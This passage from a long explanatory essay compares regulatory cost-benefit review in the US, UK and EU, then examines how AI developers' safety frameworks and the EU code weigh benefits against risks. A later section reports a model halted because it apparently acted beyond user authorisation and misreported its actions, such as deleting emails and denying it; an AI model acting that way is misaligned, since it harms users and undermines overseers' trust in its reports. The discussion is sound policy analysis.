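In the United States, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, reviews important rules before agencies publish them. President Reagan set up the system in 1981, when he required a full analysis of any rule with an annual effect of $100 million or more. The office reviewed 449 rules in 2025, 98 of them economically significant, according to *A note on rule reviews at OMB* by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a group that campaigns against regulation.

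OIRA can return a rule to the agency if the analysis is inadequate or does not justify the rule, or if the rule conflicts with the President's priorities. It seldom does so. The office returned more than 20 rules in 2001 and 2002, under the economist John Graham, but only one during Barack Obama's presidency. Cass Sunstein, who then ran the office, returned that rule, a stricter limit on ozone, in 2011 because the President did not want it. Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules* notes that the most common outcome is approval with changes. Some of those changes correct the analysis and others carry out the President's wishes, so the number of changes is a poor measure of the quality of the review.

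American courts do not enforce the requirement to do the analysis, because it comes from presidential orders that expressly give nobody a right to sue. But they can strike down a rule if Congress required the agency to consider economic effects and the agency did so badly. In 2011, a federal appeals court threw out a Securities and Exchange Commission rule that would have helped shareholders nominate company directors, because the commission had not properly assessed the rule's costs and benefits. Other laws forbid agencies from weighing costs against benefits. Arnold & Porter's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) explains that the Environmental Protection Agency may not consider costs when it sets national limits on common air pollutants, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2001.

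British courts consider whether ministers followed a proper process, not whether they reached the right conclusion. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How a rigorous impact assessment and RPC scrutiny help to defend against legal challenge* (2026) describes three cases that the government won, about plain tobacco packaging, a ban on ivory sales and changes to leasehold property. In the ivory case, the judge called some of the evidence "highly anecdotal and certainly not quantitative" but accepted the decision. The committee chose these examples to show departments why its approval is worth having, so they are not a fair sample of lawsuits.

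The Regulatory Policy Committee is an independent body that advises the British government. It rates each department's assessment as fit or not fit for purpose and publishes its opinion, but it cannot stop a bill. Sometimes its review comes too late to inform the decision. Parliament passed an emergency law on the steel industry in a single day in April 2025. As its *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Bill* (2025) records, the committee finished its review that December, and the department published the assessment in January 2026.

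The European Union's Regulatory Scrutiny Board has more power. The European Commission's *What it does* explains that a proposal with an impact assessment normally needs a positive opinion from the board, possibly with reservations, before the Commission can adopt it. After a negative opinion, officials must revise the assessment and resubmit it. If the second opinion is also negative, only one of the Commission's vice-presidents can put the proposal forward. The board has nine full-time members, four from outside the Commission, and most serve a single three-year term.

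| Reviewer | When it acts | Strongest power | How often it objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| OIRA (US) | Before the agency publishes the rule | Returning the rule | Seldom returns rules, but often obtains changes |
| US courts | After the rule is final, if someone sues | Striking down the rule | Depends on the law behind the rule |
| Regulatory Policy Committee (UK) | Usually before Parliament debates the bill | Publishing a rating of "not fit for purpose" | 30 percent of first submissions since 2023 |
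| Regulatory Scrutiny Board (EU) | Before the Commission adopts the proposal | Blocking it unless a vice-president steps in | About 40 percent of first drafts in 2016 and 2017 |

The European board publishes its opinions only after the Commission has adopted the proposal. Outsiders therefore see the reviewers' criticisms too late to influence the Commission's choice. Parliament and the member states can still use the criticisms when they debate the law.

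### Does review make the analysis better?

British figures provide some evidence that outside review improves the analysis. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How the quality of regulatory assessments compares across departments* (2026) covers 122 assessments since 2023. Only 70 percent were fit for purpose when departments first submitted them, but 95 percent were by the end. Half of the Home Office's first submissions failed, compared with one in seven from the Department for Transport.

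But the committee grades both versions, so part of the improvement may come from departments learning what it wants to read. Departments' first drafts have not improved much over time. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *RPC examines how the quality of Government analysis has changed over time* (2025) compares assessments from before April 2022 with those since April 2024. The share with a good or satisfactory cost-benefit analysis fell from 90 to 76 percent, and the share with a good or satisfactory case for the policy and list of options fell from 84 to 71 percent. Only plans for monitoring the results improved, from 63 to 71 percent. The declines may be partly due to haste, since the committee's *RPC corporate report 2024 to 2025* describes a new government that wanted to legislate quickly after the 2024 election.

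American researchers have scored official analyses. Robert Hahn and Patrick Dudley examined 74 analyses by the Environmental Protection Agency from the Reagan, Bush and Clinton years, and reported in 2007 that more than 70 percent gave no figure for net benefits and that quality had shown no clear trend over time. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, later had economists score proposed rules on 12 questions worth up to five points each. From 2008, under both Bush and Obama, the average score was less than half of the 60 points available. Caroline Cecot, Robert Hahn and colleagues found in 2008 that European impact assessments tended to be better when the proposal was expected to cost more, which suggests that officials put more effort into the proposals that matter most.

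A scorecard can show whether an analyst discussed alternatives and reported net benefits, but not whether the numbers were right, so a complete analysis with a badly wrong forecast would still score well. To check accuracy, researchers have to go back years later and compare the predictions with what happened.

### How close were the predictions?

*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared the direct costs that regulators predicted for 25 environmental and workplace safety rules with later estimates of the actual costs. The predictions of total cost were too high for 12 rules and too low for six.

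New technology explains part of this. Once a rule gives firms a reason to cut pollution, they often find cheaper ways to do it than anyone had foreseen. But Harrington and colleagues also found that regulators often overestimated how much pollution a rule would remove. Suppose a rule is expected to cost $100 million and bring $200 million in benefits, but firms make only half of the expected cuts. The actual cost might be $50 million, and critics could say regulators had exaggerated the cost. But the benefits would also be only about $100 million, so the net gain would be half as large as predicted.

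Other surveys of past rules have also found more overestimates than underestimates, and many report that the average ratio of predicted to actual cost is above 1. But that average can be above 1 even when agencies don't overestimate the total cost. If one agency predicts $200 million and the actual cost is $100 million, the ratio is 2. If another predicts $100 million and the actual cost is $200 million, the ratio is 0.5. The average ratio is 1.25, although the predicted and actual totals are both $300 million.

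Researchers also study only the rules for which they can find data. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, could draw on peer-reviewed studies of just 13 significant rules from the Environmental Protection Agency. Most of those studies looked at how firms complied, and only some had evidence about parts of the cost per unit. Benefits are even harder to check, because nobody can identify the people who would have died without a rule. Economists can estimate their number from health records, but only with a model, often one much like the one used for the original prediction.

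Forecasts for public works usually err in the project's favour. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) compared forecasts with results for 2,062 public investments, including dams, railways, roads and power plants, in 104 countries. According to Oxford's Saïd Business School, forecasters typically overestimated the ratio of benefits to costs by 50 to 200 percent. Suppose a railway is forecast to cost $1 billion and bring $1.5 billion in benefits, a ratio of 1.5. If it costs 40 percent more and brings a third less, the ratio is only 0.71. The forecast ratio was 110 percent too high, and the country would have been better off without the railway.

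Flyvbjerg has long argued that optimism and deliberate misrepresentation cause most of these errors. In 2018, critics including the engineering researchers Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui replied that some overruns look large because researchers measure them from estimates made before engineers had settled the design. They also argued that there was too little evidence of deception. For example, a road project that grows from two lanes to four will cost more than the first estimate, but it will also carry more traffic.

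Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau showed in 2013 that unbiased forecasts can produce the same pattern. Suppose two roads would each bring $100 million in benefits, and each forecast is independently equally likely to be $80 million or $120 million. The government builds the road with the higher forecast. At least one forecast is $120 million three times out of four, so the chosen road has an average forecast of $110 million (0.75 × 120 + 0.25 × 80). On average, its benefits will fall $10 million short of the forecast, although neither forecast was biased. This selection effect is probably part of the explanation, but it could account for an overestimate of 200 percent only if forecasters made very large random errors.

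Whatever the cause, anyone who accepts such forecasts without adjusting them will approve too many projects. Flyvbjerg and Bester recommend adjusting each forecast using the record of similar projects, rewarding forecasters for accuracy, and having independent auditors check the work. The British Treasury has long asked for a similar adjustment. Its guidance suggests adding up to 66 percent to an early cost estimate for an unusual civil engineering project, then reducing the addition as planners deal with the causes of past overruns.

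The two kinds of forecast err in opposite directions, probably because their information comes from people with opposite interests. Regulators get much of their information about costs from the firms that will have to pay, and those firms gain if the rule looks expensive. Information about a new railway often comes from people who want to build it. A reviewer who knows where a number came from can often guess which way it is likely to be wrong.

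### The EPA stops pricing the benefits of cleaner air

In January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule on gas turbine emissions without putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, as it had done before. Its analysis still gave figures for emissions and compliance costs, but described the health effects in words. *Counting the Benefits of Clean Air Regulations* (Milford, 2026) called this a sharp change from past practice. For several decades, the health benefits of reducing these two pollutants had made up most of the estimated benefits of all US federal regulation.

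The rule was minor. The agency expected it to cut nitrogen oxide emissions by between 15 and 296 tons in 2032. The change of method did not affect the emission limits, which by law depend on the available technology. But the agency intends to leave these values out of other analyses until it is confident enough in its modelling. It promised to have experts review any new method.

The EPA argued that its earlier estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision". It objected to publishing single figures instead of ranges, and thought the effects had become more uncertain as the air got cleaner. It especially doubted the benefits of reducing pollution already below the national limits. It also pointed out that most of the benefits of many rules meant to control other pollutants had come from reducing fine particles and ozone.

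*How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, from the economic research institute Resources for the Future, answers these points in turn. The EPA had published ranges for decades. Its free software, BenMAP, calculates a probability distribution for each health effect and its value. The agency also ran sensitivity tests with different studies and pollution levels. On the advice of the National Academies, it had once asked a panel of experts how uncertain they were about the link between fine particles and early death.

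Expert reviewers have repeatedly concluded that fine particles cause early deaths and that there is no known safe level. The EPA's doubts about very clean air have some basis, since it had acknowledged that the relationship was less certain below 8 micrograms per cubic metre. That uncertainty justifies using a wider range for those benefits, but it doesn't justify leaving them out. A rule's benefits also include those from reducing pollutants it doesn't name. If filters for mercury also remove fine particles, the longer lives that result are a benefit of the mercury rule.

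The agency treated costs differently. Its analysis of the turbine rule has only six lines on how uncertain they are, followed by a comment that they may be overestimates. Many readers who see a cost of, say, $50 million beside a list of illnesses will count the illnesses as zero. Knowing the tons of pollution does not help them much. The Salata Institute's *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution* explains that the same emissions can do very different amounts of harm, depending on who breathes them.

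A break-even calculation would have dealt with the uncertainty better. In 2024 the EPA lowered its limit for fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre. It estimated that in 2032 this would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths and bring net benefits of up to $46 billion, or as much as $77 for every dollar spent. These figures imply a cost of about $600 million. If each death avoided is worth $14.2 million, as the transportation department assumes, the limit is worth its cost if it prevents at least 43 deaths. The EPA's upper estimate of deaths prevented could be a hundred times too high and the limit would still be worth its cost. For a rule with much smaller benefits, the same calculation might show that the uncertainty could change the decision.

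Many critics focused on the value of a statistical life. The Regulatory Review's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat* objected that agencies under presidents of both parties had relied for decades on a broad consensus about how to value a lower risk of death. That consensus rests heavily on wage studies that Viscusi (the critic of distributional weights) and others pioneered. The method the EPA set aside was therefore long established and did not originate with advocates of more regulation.

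The lawyers at Arnold & Porter thought much of the criticism was political. They noted that Congress had deliberately avoided making clean air depend on a price for human life, and that the law had greatly improved public health without one. A June 2026 court ruling supports them on the legal point. *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule* (King, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court refused the Trump administration's request to cancel the 2024 limit on fine particles.

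The figures still matter when an agency has to explain a choice to the public. In September 2026 the EPA repealed its limits on greenhouse gases from power plants, having already repealed those for vehicles in February. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated that these and related changes would cause 95,000 early deaths between 2032 and 2050 through dirtier air. For the power plant repeal alone, it valued the lost health benefits at more than twice the savings the EPA had estimated. The institute is a critic of the policy, and its estimate needs checking as much as any other. But the EPA no longer publishes its own figure for these benefits, so readers have no official number to compare it with.

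### Missing options and the wrong question

Reviewers could notice the EPA's omission because the analysis mentioned the health effects and left their value blank. They can also find wrong sums, outdated sources and costs counted twice. But if nobody thought of an option, nothing in the analysis shows that it is missing.

Suppose the highway agency could cut rumble strips into the centre of the road to make a loud noise when a car drifts across. If the strips cost $3 million and prevented 40 percent of deaths, their net present value would be about $82 million, compared with $54 million for the concrete wall. Once they were in place, neither barrier would be worth its cost, so the acceptable risk would be 0.6 deaths a year instead of 0.2. A reviewer wouldn't discover this by rerunning the agency's spreadsheet, even ten thousand times, because every run compares the same three options.

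Reviewers sometimes object when the list of options is obviously too short. In March 2025 the Home Office submitted an assessment of a legal duty to report child sexual abuse. The Regulatory Policy Committee accepted the reasons for acting but rated the assessment not fit for purpose, partly because it focused on comparing the department's preferred option with doing nothing (*Mandatory Reporting Duty for Child Sexual Abuse*, 2025). An American court made a similar objection in 1991, when it overturned most of a ban on asbestos. The EPA had compared a ban with no further regulation, and had not worked out what less drastic rules would cost or how many lives they would save. Reviewers could spot both gaps by counting the options, but it is much harder to notice that a list of five sensible options lacks a better sixth.

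A reviewer can also approve an analysis that is sound but answers the wrong question. In the 1980s the US Department of Energy was looking for a place to bury highly radioactive waste. By law it had to nominate at least five sites and recommend three for detailed study, which involved digging shafts to the depth of the repository. The department expected this to cost more than $500 million per site.

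The department's first attempt, in 1984, used three simple methods to combine the sites' rankings on different guidelines. After many people criticised the methods, the department hired decision analysts to do the work properly. Merkhofer and Keeney (1987) describe the result in *A Multiattribute Utility Analysis of Alternative Sites for the Disposal of Nuclear Waste*. The analysts scored the five sites on deaths among workers and the public, damage to the environment and local communities, and cost. They also estimated how much radioactive material might escape during the first 10,000 years after the repository closed and over the following 90,000. Technical specialists estimated the effects, while the department's managers supplied the value judgements, such as how much to spend to avoid a death.

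The Department of Energy's report (1986) met most of the requirements for a reviewable analysis. It stated the scores, probabilities and weights, and tested the ranking against different costs, trade-offs and attitudes to risk. It also showed the results for every possible division of weight between the years before the repository closed and the years after. A board of the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the work and considered the method appropriate, but criticised the department for relying on its own staff and contractors for technical judgements rather than independent experts.

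Yucca Mountain in Nevada ranked first, followed by Richton Dome in Mississippi, Deaf Smith County in Texas, Davis Canyon in Utah and Hanford in Washington State. Hanford was last largely because a repository there would have cost billions of dollars more. On 28 May 1986, the Secretary of Energy announced that the President had approved three sites for study. The Radioactive Exchange's *WA, NV, TX Selected for 1st HLW Repository* (1986) reported that they were in Washington, Nevada and Texas. The department had therefore chosen the sites that ranked first, third and last.

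Many people suspected a political motive, and they had a strong case because the department had published its own ranking. But the department had a reasonable argument for departing from it. It had warned in the report's foreword that the three best sites might not make the best set of three. The Mississippi, Texas and Utah sites were all in salt, while the Nevada site was in volcanic tuff and the Washington site was in basalt. If the top three sites had gone forward and salt had turned out to be unsuitable, two of the three would have failed together.

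The analysts had ranked individual sites, but the department had to choose a set. In a second paper in 1987, Keeney compared sets directly and estimated that another group of three would have been about $400 million better than the one the department chose. Studying the sites one at a time, and stopping when one proved suitable, would have been $1.7 billion to $2 billion better, mostly because the department would probably have had to dig fewer shafts. Testing the weights or scores in the original analysis could not have revealed this, because the analysis did not include studying the sites in sequence as an option.

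Congress ended the comparison in December 1987 by ordering the department to study only Yucca Mountain, which had come first in the ranking. Nevada fought the decision for decades, and the federal government stopped funding the project in 2011. The analysts had counted a repository's effects on local communities, but not the chance that a state would block its construction.

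## What do AI safety frameworks and codes say about weighing benefits against risks?

Developers of frontier AI models publish far less about how they decide what risk is acceptable than the Department of Energy did about its choice of waste sites. Their main documents on this are safety frameworks, which set out each company's rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its own models. Most frameworks contain thresholds, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and describe the safeguards a model needs once it reaches one.

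A company that weighs benefits could set a higher threshold for a useful capability, choose safeguards that don't restrict legitimate users, or release a risky model because it expects the benefits to outweigh the harm. All the big developers mention benefits somewhere, but of Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, only Anthropic promises to explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks.

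### Meta drops a sentence

In version 1.1 of its framework, Meta (2025) sorted models into moderate, high and critical risk. A model was critical if it would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario, such as a fully automated attack on a well-defended company network, and Meta could not reduce that risk. Meta would stop developing such a model. A high-risk model gave significant help towards a catastrophic scenario, and Meta would not release it until safeguards had brought the risk down to moderate. For all models below the critical level, Meta promised to "take into account both potential risks and benefits" when deciding how to develop and release them.

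Meta had already ruled out releasing high-risk models, so benefits could affect a release only if the risk was moderate. Benefits could have mattered more when Meta decided whether to keep working on a high-risk model internally.

Version 2, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, took effect on 7 April 2026 without that sentence, and the change log does not list the removal. As in 2025, Meta lists a model's "anticipated benefits" at the planning stage to help find comparable models. Before deployment, staff assess the risk that remains after safeguards, and an executive then approves the model or asks for more tests or safeguards. Meta does not mention benefits in its description of this step.

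Meta returns to benefits near the end of the document, in a section that has barely changed since 2025. It writes that "considering both benefits and risks in making decisions" can preserve the benefits of AI while keeping risk at an appropriate level. Under the table of thresholds, Meta may deploy a high-risk or critical model only after safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. The table makes no exception for very useful models, though the sentence about benefits could suggest one if read alone. For models already at moderate risk, Meta "may also consider additional factors", which could include benefits. In both versions, then, benefits can influence what Meta does with a model only if Meta already considers it safe enough.

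Benefits have a clearer effect on the choice of safeguards. If a model becomes good at finding security flaws, Meta plans to study whether the model helps defenders more than attackers, and to consider giving defenders special access. Meta also sees advantages in letting trusted scientists use models with fewer restrictions.

Some of Meta's numerical limits involve the same trade-off. For example, it would require a model to refuse or answer safely at least 80 percent of the time on BioTIER, a test using information that could help someone develop biological weapons, and at least 40 percent of the time against a typical set of attempts to get around the safeguards. Raising these minimums would probably block more legitimate biologists, and lowering them would let through more dangerous answers. Meta doesn't explain how it chose either number, so outsiders can't tell how much weight it gives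 each kind of mistake.

### Anthropic's risk-benefit determination

Anthropic has moved in the other direction. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 took effect, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a comprehensive rewrite. In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, the company aims to ensure that, for the world at large, "the benefits of our models exceed their costs".

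Anthropic must publish a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Each report must include a "risk-benefit determination", in which the company explains whether it believes the benefits justify the risks and, if so, why. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and make the final decision about any resulting plans.

Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The industry recommendations do not depend on benefits. For example, developers of highly trusted AI systems should make a strong argument that those systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later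 global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic says it can't commit to following all of its recommendations alone. But if it had a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor would soon match it, it would delay development and deployment until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained.

When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between Risk Reports, it must publish an analysis of the model's risks, but the policy does not require a new risk-benefit determination. People could therefore be using a model for months before Anthropic explains publicly why its benefits justify its risks.

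Anthropic applied the new rule in its February 2026 Risk Report. According to the contents page, the discussion of benefits takes up about four pages and the determination itself less than one. The benefits discussed are those of "Anthropic's operating as a frontier AI company", which include informing the world about AI and making safer practices practical. These may be good reasons for the company to exist, but they are much weaker reasons for releasing a particular model now instead of testing it for another three months, because Anthropic would still be a frontier company after the delay.

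Another Anthropic report, published in August, concluded that the company's models still passed a "societal cost-benefit test", according to the investment site Webull. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was glad that the company had assessed both the total risk from its models and the amount they add to the risk from everyone else's. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, had not used its power to request an outside review, and Mowshowitz thought it should next time.

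### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, begins by acknowledging that AI models create significant benefits as well as new risks. But it does not mention benefits when it describes how OpenAI accepts risks and chooses safeguards. OpenAI considers how likely and how large the remaining harm could be, then adds a safety margin. If the result is above an acceptable level, OpenAI will not deploy the model without further safeguards. The framework gives no figure for that level.

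OpenAI (2026) says its older *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The framework opens with almost the same sentence about benefits and risks. In it, OpenAI also reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

When Google DeepMind announced its first framework in May 2024, it wrote about weighing the overall benefits of its models against the risks. Version 3, from September 2025, has a narrower test for release. Once a model reaches one of the company's critical capability levels, a governance body has to approve a safety case before the company deploys the model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

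xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, allowed for a real comparison in its framework of August 2025. It gave the example of a model with a high risk of some kinds of cyber misuse, which might still be worth releasing if it helped defenders more than attackers or reduced the total number of catastrophes. This avoids some of the difficulties of cost-benefit analysis because the gains and losses are of the same kind. Nobody has to put a price on a cyberattack to compare attacks prevented with attacks caused, although someone still has to estimate both.

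| Company | Version and date | Where benefits appear | Test for deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1.1, February 2025 | Planning, and decisions about models below the critical level | Risk is moderate |
| Meta | 2, April 2026 | Planning, safeguards and a general statement about decisions | Remaining risk is moderate or lower |
| Anthropic | 3.4, July 2026 | A published judgement every three to six months | Executives decide, and explain whether benefits justify risks |
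| OpenAI | Governance framework, May 2026 | Introduction | Remaining risk is acceptable |
| Google DeepMind | 3, September 2025 | Announcement of the first version | Safety case is adequate |

### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include large-scale harm to health, safety or society. Companies can show that they comply through a voluntary Code of Practice published in July 2025, which Meta declined to sign.

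Companies that sign the code accept Commitment 4, on deciding which risks are acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, they set criteria for each risk, usually tiers based on what a model can do. They must explain why these criteria ensure that the risks are acceptable, and leave a safety margin when they apply them. Under Measure 4.2, they may develop, sell or use a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must take steps such as adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model, and then assess the risks again.

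Neither measure mentions benefits, so a company cannot defend a risk it has found unacceptable by pointing to a model's usefulness. But the company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and it can consider benefits when it sets them. The rule on going ahead became firmer during drafting. Under the third draft, from March 2025, companies would have used the comparison with their criteria only to inform the decision.

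The code's introductory recitals mention proportionality and precaution, but neither recital provides a basis for weighing benefits against risks. Proportionality here means matching the amount of scrutiny to the size of the risk, so a company can write a shorter assessment for a less dangerous model. The recital on precaution concerns risks that nobody can yet fully assess because the data are missing or poor.

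*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, April 2026) reviewed how developers were managing such risks. It explains that the safety margin has to allow for models that improve after testing, tests that miss what a model can do, and users who defeat the safeguards, and it found that developers often left this margin out. OpenAI's framework, published in May 2026, includes one. Like the code, it also requires a written justification for accepting a risk, including the conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. OpenAI wrote the document partly as its public summary for the code, so the omission of benefits may reflect what European regulators ask for more than how OpenAI's leaders decide.

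The international standard for medical devices, ISO 14971, has a clearer rule. A manufacturer first compares each remaining risk with criteria it has set. If a risk doesn't meet them and reducing it further isn't practicable, the manufacturer may still try to show that the medical benefits outweigh it. This works fairly well for a heart valve, because the patient who bears the risk also gets the benefit and doctors have evidence about both. A frontier AI model can endanger people who never use it, so the same rule would raise problems of consent and compensation, as when a city moves a fuel depot into a poor district.

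### "Unreasonable risk" in American law

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a large model if it posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, with a similar ban on deployment that used the same phrase. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to one California had passed in the meantime.

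American courts regularly decide what is unreasonable. In a 1947 case about a drifting barge, Judge Learned Hand proposed that people are negligent if they omit a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the probability of that harm. By this formula, a developer should pay $20 million for a safeguard that removes a 1 percent chance of $5 billion in damage, because the expected saving is $50 million. If the safeguard cost $80 million, omitting it could be reasonable. If the only effective precaution is to withhold the model, its cost includes the value of everything users would have gained from the model. A ban on unreasonable risk could therefore have allowed courts to consider benefits, even though neither bill told developers to weigh them.

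But the phrase "unreasonable risk" can also exclude benefits. Since 2016, the US law on toxic chemicals has required the Environmental Protection Agency to decide whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk without considering costs or other factors unrelated to risk. Legislators can specify whether benefits count, but the AI bills left that question to the courts.

California's current law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of September 2025, leaves developers to decide whether and how to weigh benefits against risks. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and how they review the safeguards before deploying it. The law defines a catastrophe partly by size, as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It does not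 set a probability above which a developer must stop or require an account of benefits, so a company could comply using either Anthropic's approach or OpenAI's.

### What the balancing language leaves open

Anthropic intends to count benefits to the world, and Meta writes about benefits to society and to "our community". Neither company explains how it would separate these from benefits to itself, even though a hurried release can be good for the developer and bad for the world. In some cases, Anthropic's policy also lets the company count its own ability to contribute to safety research and policy as a benefit. Since that ability depends partly on having good models and plenty of money, almost any commercial success could count as a benefit to the world. This argument may be right for a company that does useful safety work, but the company itself is in a poor position to judge whether the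 argument is right.

Anthropic has taken some steps to address this conflict of interest. At least 200 employees see the full Risk Report, and outside reviewers can publish their disagreements. But Anthropic has to get an outside review only if the Trust requests one, or if a report covers models capable of automating AI research and leaves out information that outside researchers would need. Meta promises to publish its reasons for each deployment decision, but only under headings for each kind of risk, so it could comply without describing any benefits.

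The choice of alternative matters just as much. A company can compare releasing a model with never releasing it, releasing it later, or a world in which competitors release similar models anyway. The last comparison measures marginal risk, the risk that one company's model adds. Suppose five companies offer models that would be equally useful to terrorists, and the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 2 percent as long as any of the models is available. If one company withdraws its model, the chance stays at 2 percent, so each company can truthfully say that its marginal risk is zero, even though the five together created the entire 2 percent risk.

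If Anthropic relies on this argument when total industry risk is high, its rules require a report that compares its models and safeguards with its competitors', describes the benefits of continuing, and explains what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must also approve the report. These rules make the reasoning easier to see, but they don't remove the problem, since all five companies could write such a report and carry on.

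Ziosi and colleagues found that developers also disagree about what to measure marginal risk against. Some use human performance or an earlier state of the world, while others use their own last model or a competitor's. Comparing against a recent model can hide a steady rise in risk. If each new model is 10 percent riskier than the one before, every release looks like a small increase, but the tenth is about 2.6 times as risky as the original model.

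### Is it better to be vague?

Meta makes the best case for leaving the method open. It points out that benefits and risks appear gradually and at different times, and that many are hard to measure. For example, an AI model might help chemists find a new catalyst, but the catalyst's value would also depend on other discoveries. Even when a benefit has a dollar value, people can disagree about how much it matters to society. Anthropic similarly says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests or safeguards future models will need. A company that had fixed an exact formula in 2023, when most people used AI through a chat window, might now be applying it to agents that work alone for hours.

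These are good reasons to avoid a rigid formula, but they don't justify a company keeping its estimates to itself. The Environmental Protection Agency gave a similar reason when it stopped putting a dollar value on the benefits of cleaner air, but it could have published a range instead. A company doesn't need data to name the alternatives it considered or the people whose benefits it counted. Vague wording also makes it hard to tell whether a company has broken its own rule. If it says in March that benefits justify a small risk, and in September that they justify one five times as large, nobody can tell whether it has loosened its standards or its models have become more useful.

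Ziosi and colleagues doubt that cost-benefit analysis can fill the gap. Citing an international standard on risk assessment, they call it poorly suited to situations where safety is critical and uncertainty is high. They also say it is hard to apply to public goods and to harms that cannot be quantified. They list decision trees, weighted scoring of several objectives and robust decision making as alternatives, but consider all these methods largely untested for frontier AI. Their paper does not recommend an approach for developers, because its purpose is to identify problems for others to solve.

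Their objection is strongest against a single estimate of a new model's net benefit, because that estimate would depend on guesses about both the benefits and the chance of disaster. It is weaker against comparing options, which the Port of Los Angeles did without an agreed forecast of sea level.

The review also raises the problem of how to combine different risks, which few frameworks address. A model might make cyberattacks easier while helping scientists produce vaccines faster. Some industries use a principle called "globally at least equivalent", under which a company may accept a new risk if it reduces other risks by at least as much. Developers usually judge each risk separately, and Ziosi and colleagues say it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should rule out a model that makes people safer overall.

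### OpenAI withholds a model

In late September 2026, OpenAI halted the roll-out of a new model over safety concerns. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected the views of several scientists. They discussed how the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised and did not always report accurately what it had done. For instance, an agent with access to someone's email might delete messages without permission and then deny it.

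The decision fits OpenAI's published rule against deploying a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, but it is hard to check against that rule. OpenAI's governance framework has tiers for loss of control, some of which mention evading human oversight, but the company describes most of them as exploratory. Fazl Barez of Oxford University welcomed the halt but said that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by scope and authorisation. Barez wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how the company had made the decision.

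OpenAI had given a clearer reason in another case. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), it said it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities" in an upcoming model called Astra. Its *Preparedness Framework* defines this level, so outsiders could look up what was supposed to happen next. OpenAI also noted that such models can strengthen defences as well as enable attacks, but it based its conclusion about the threshold on what Astra could do, not on whether defenders would gain more than attackers.

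Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it peculiar that anyone would debate the September halt, since nobody asks whether a carmaker should sell a car knowing that its brakes sometimes fail. Weighing the options can also explain this example, though it makes withholding the model seem like a matter of principle. All brakes fail occasionally, and people still buy cars because driving is useful and the failures are rare. Selling a car with a known fault is wrong because the maker could fix it first, at a small cost compared with the deaths prevented.

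The same reasoning would support OpenAI's decision if a short delay was likely to fix the model. Users would lose a few weeks or months of benefits and gain an agent that followed their instructions. If nobody knew how to fix the fault, OpenAI would have had a harder choice between waiting indefinitely and offering a restricted version, perhaps without access to files and accounts. Baronchelli noted that the information released so far did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Without an estimate of that likelihood and of the time needed for repairs, outsiders can see that OpenAI chose a cautious option but can't judge whether it was the best one.

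## What have economic models of AI catastrophe found?

Economists who study AI catastrophe have no reliable estimate of its probability, so they assume one, work out the best decision, and then vary the probability to see whether the decision changes.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagined a planner in charge of an AI that makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year, five times the usual American rate. Each year the AI runs, it also has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. The planner has to decide how many years to run it before switching it off for good.

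### How long should the AI run?

To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the danger arrive at once. If humanity survives, everyone then enjoys the same level of consumption for ever. If the planner runs the AI for T years, expected welfare is:

Expected welfare = e^(−δT) × (N ÷ ρ) × u(c₀e^(gT))

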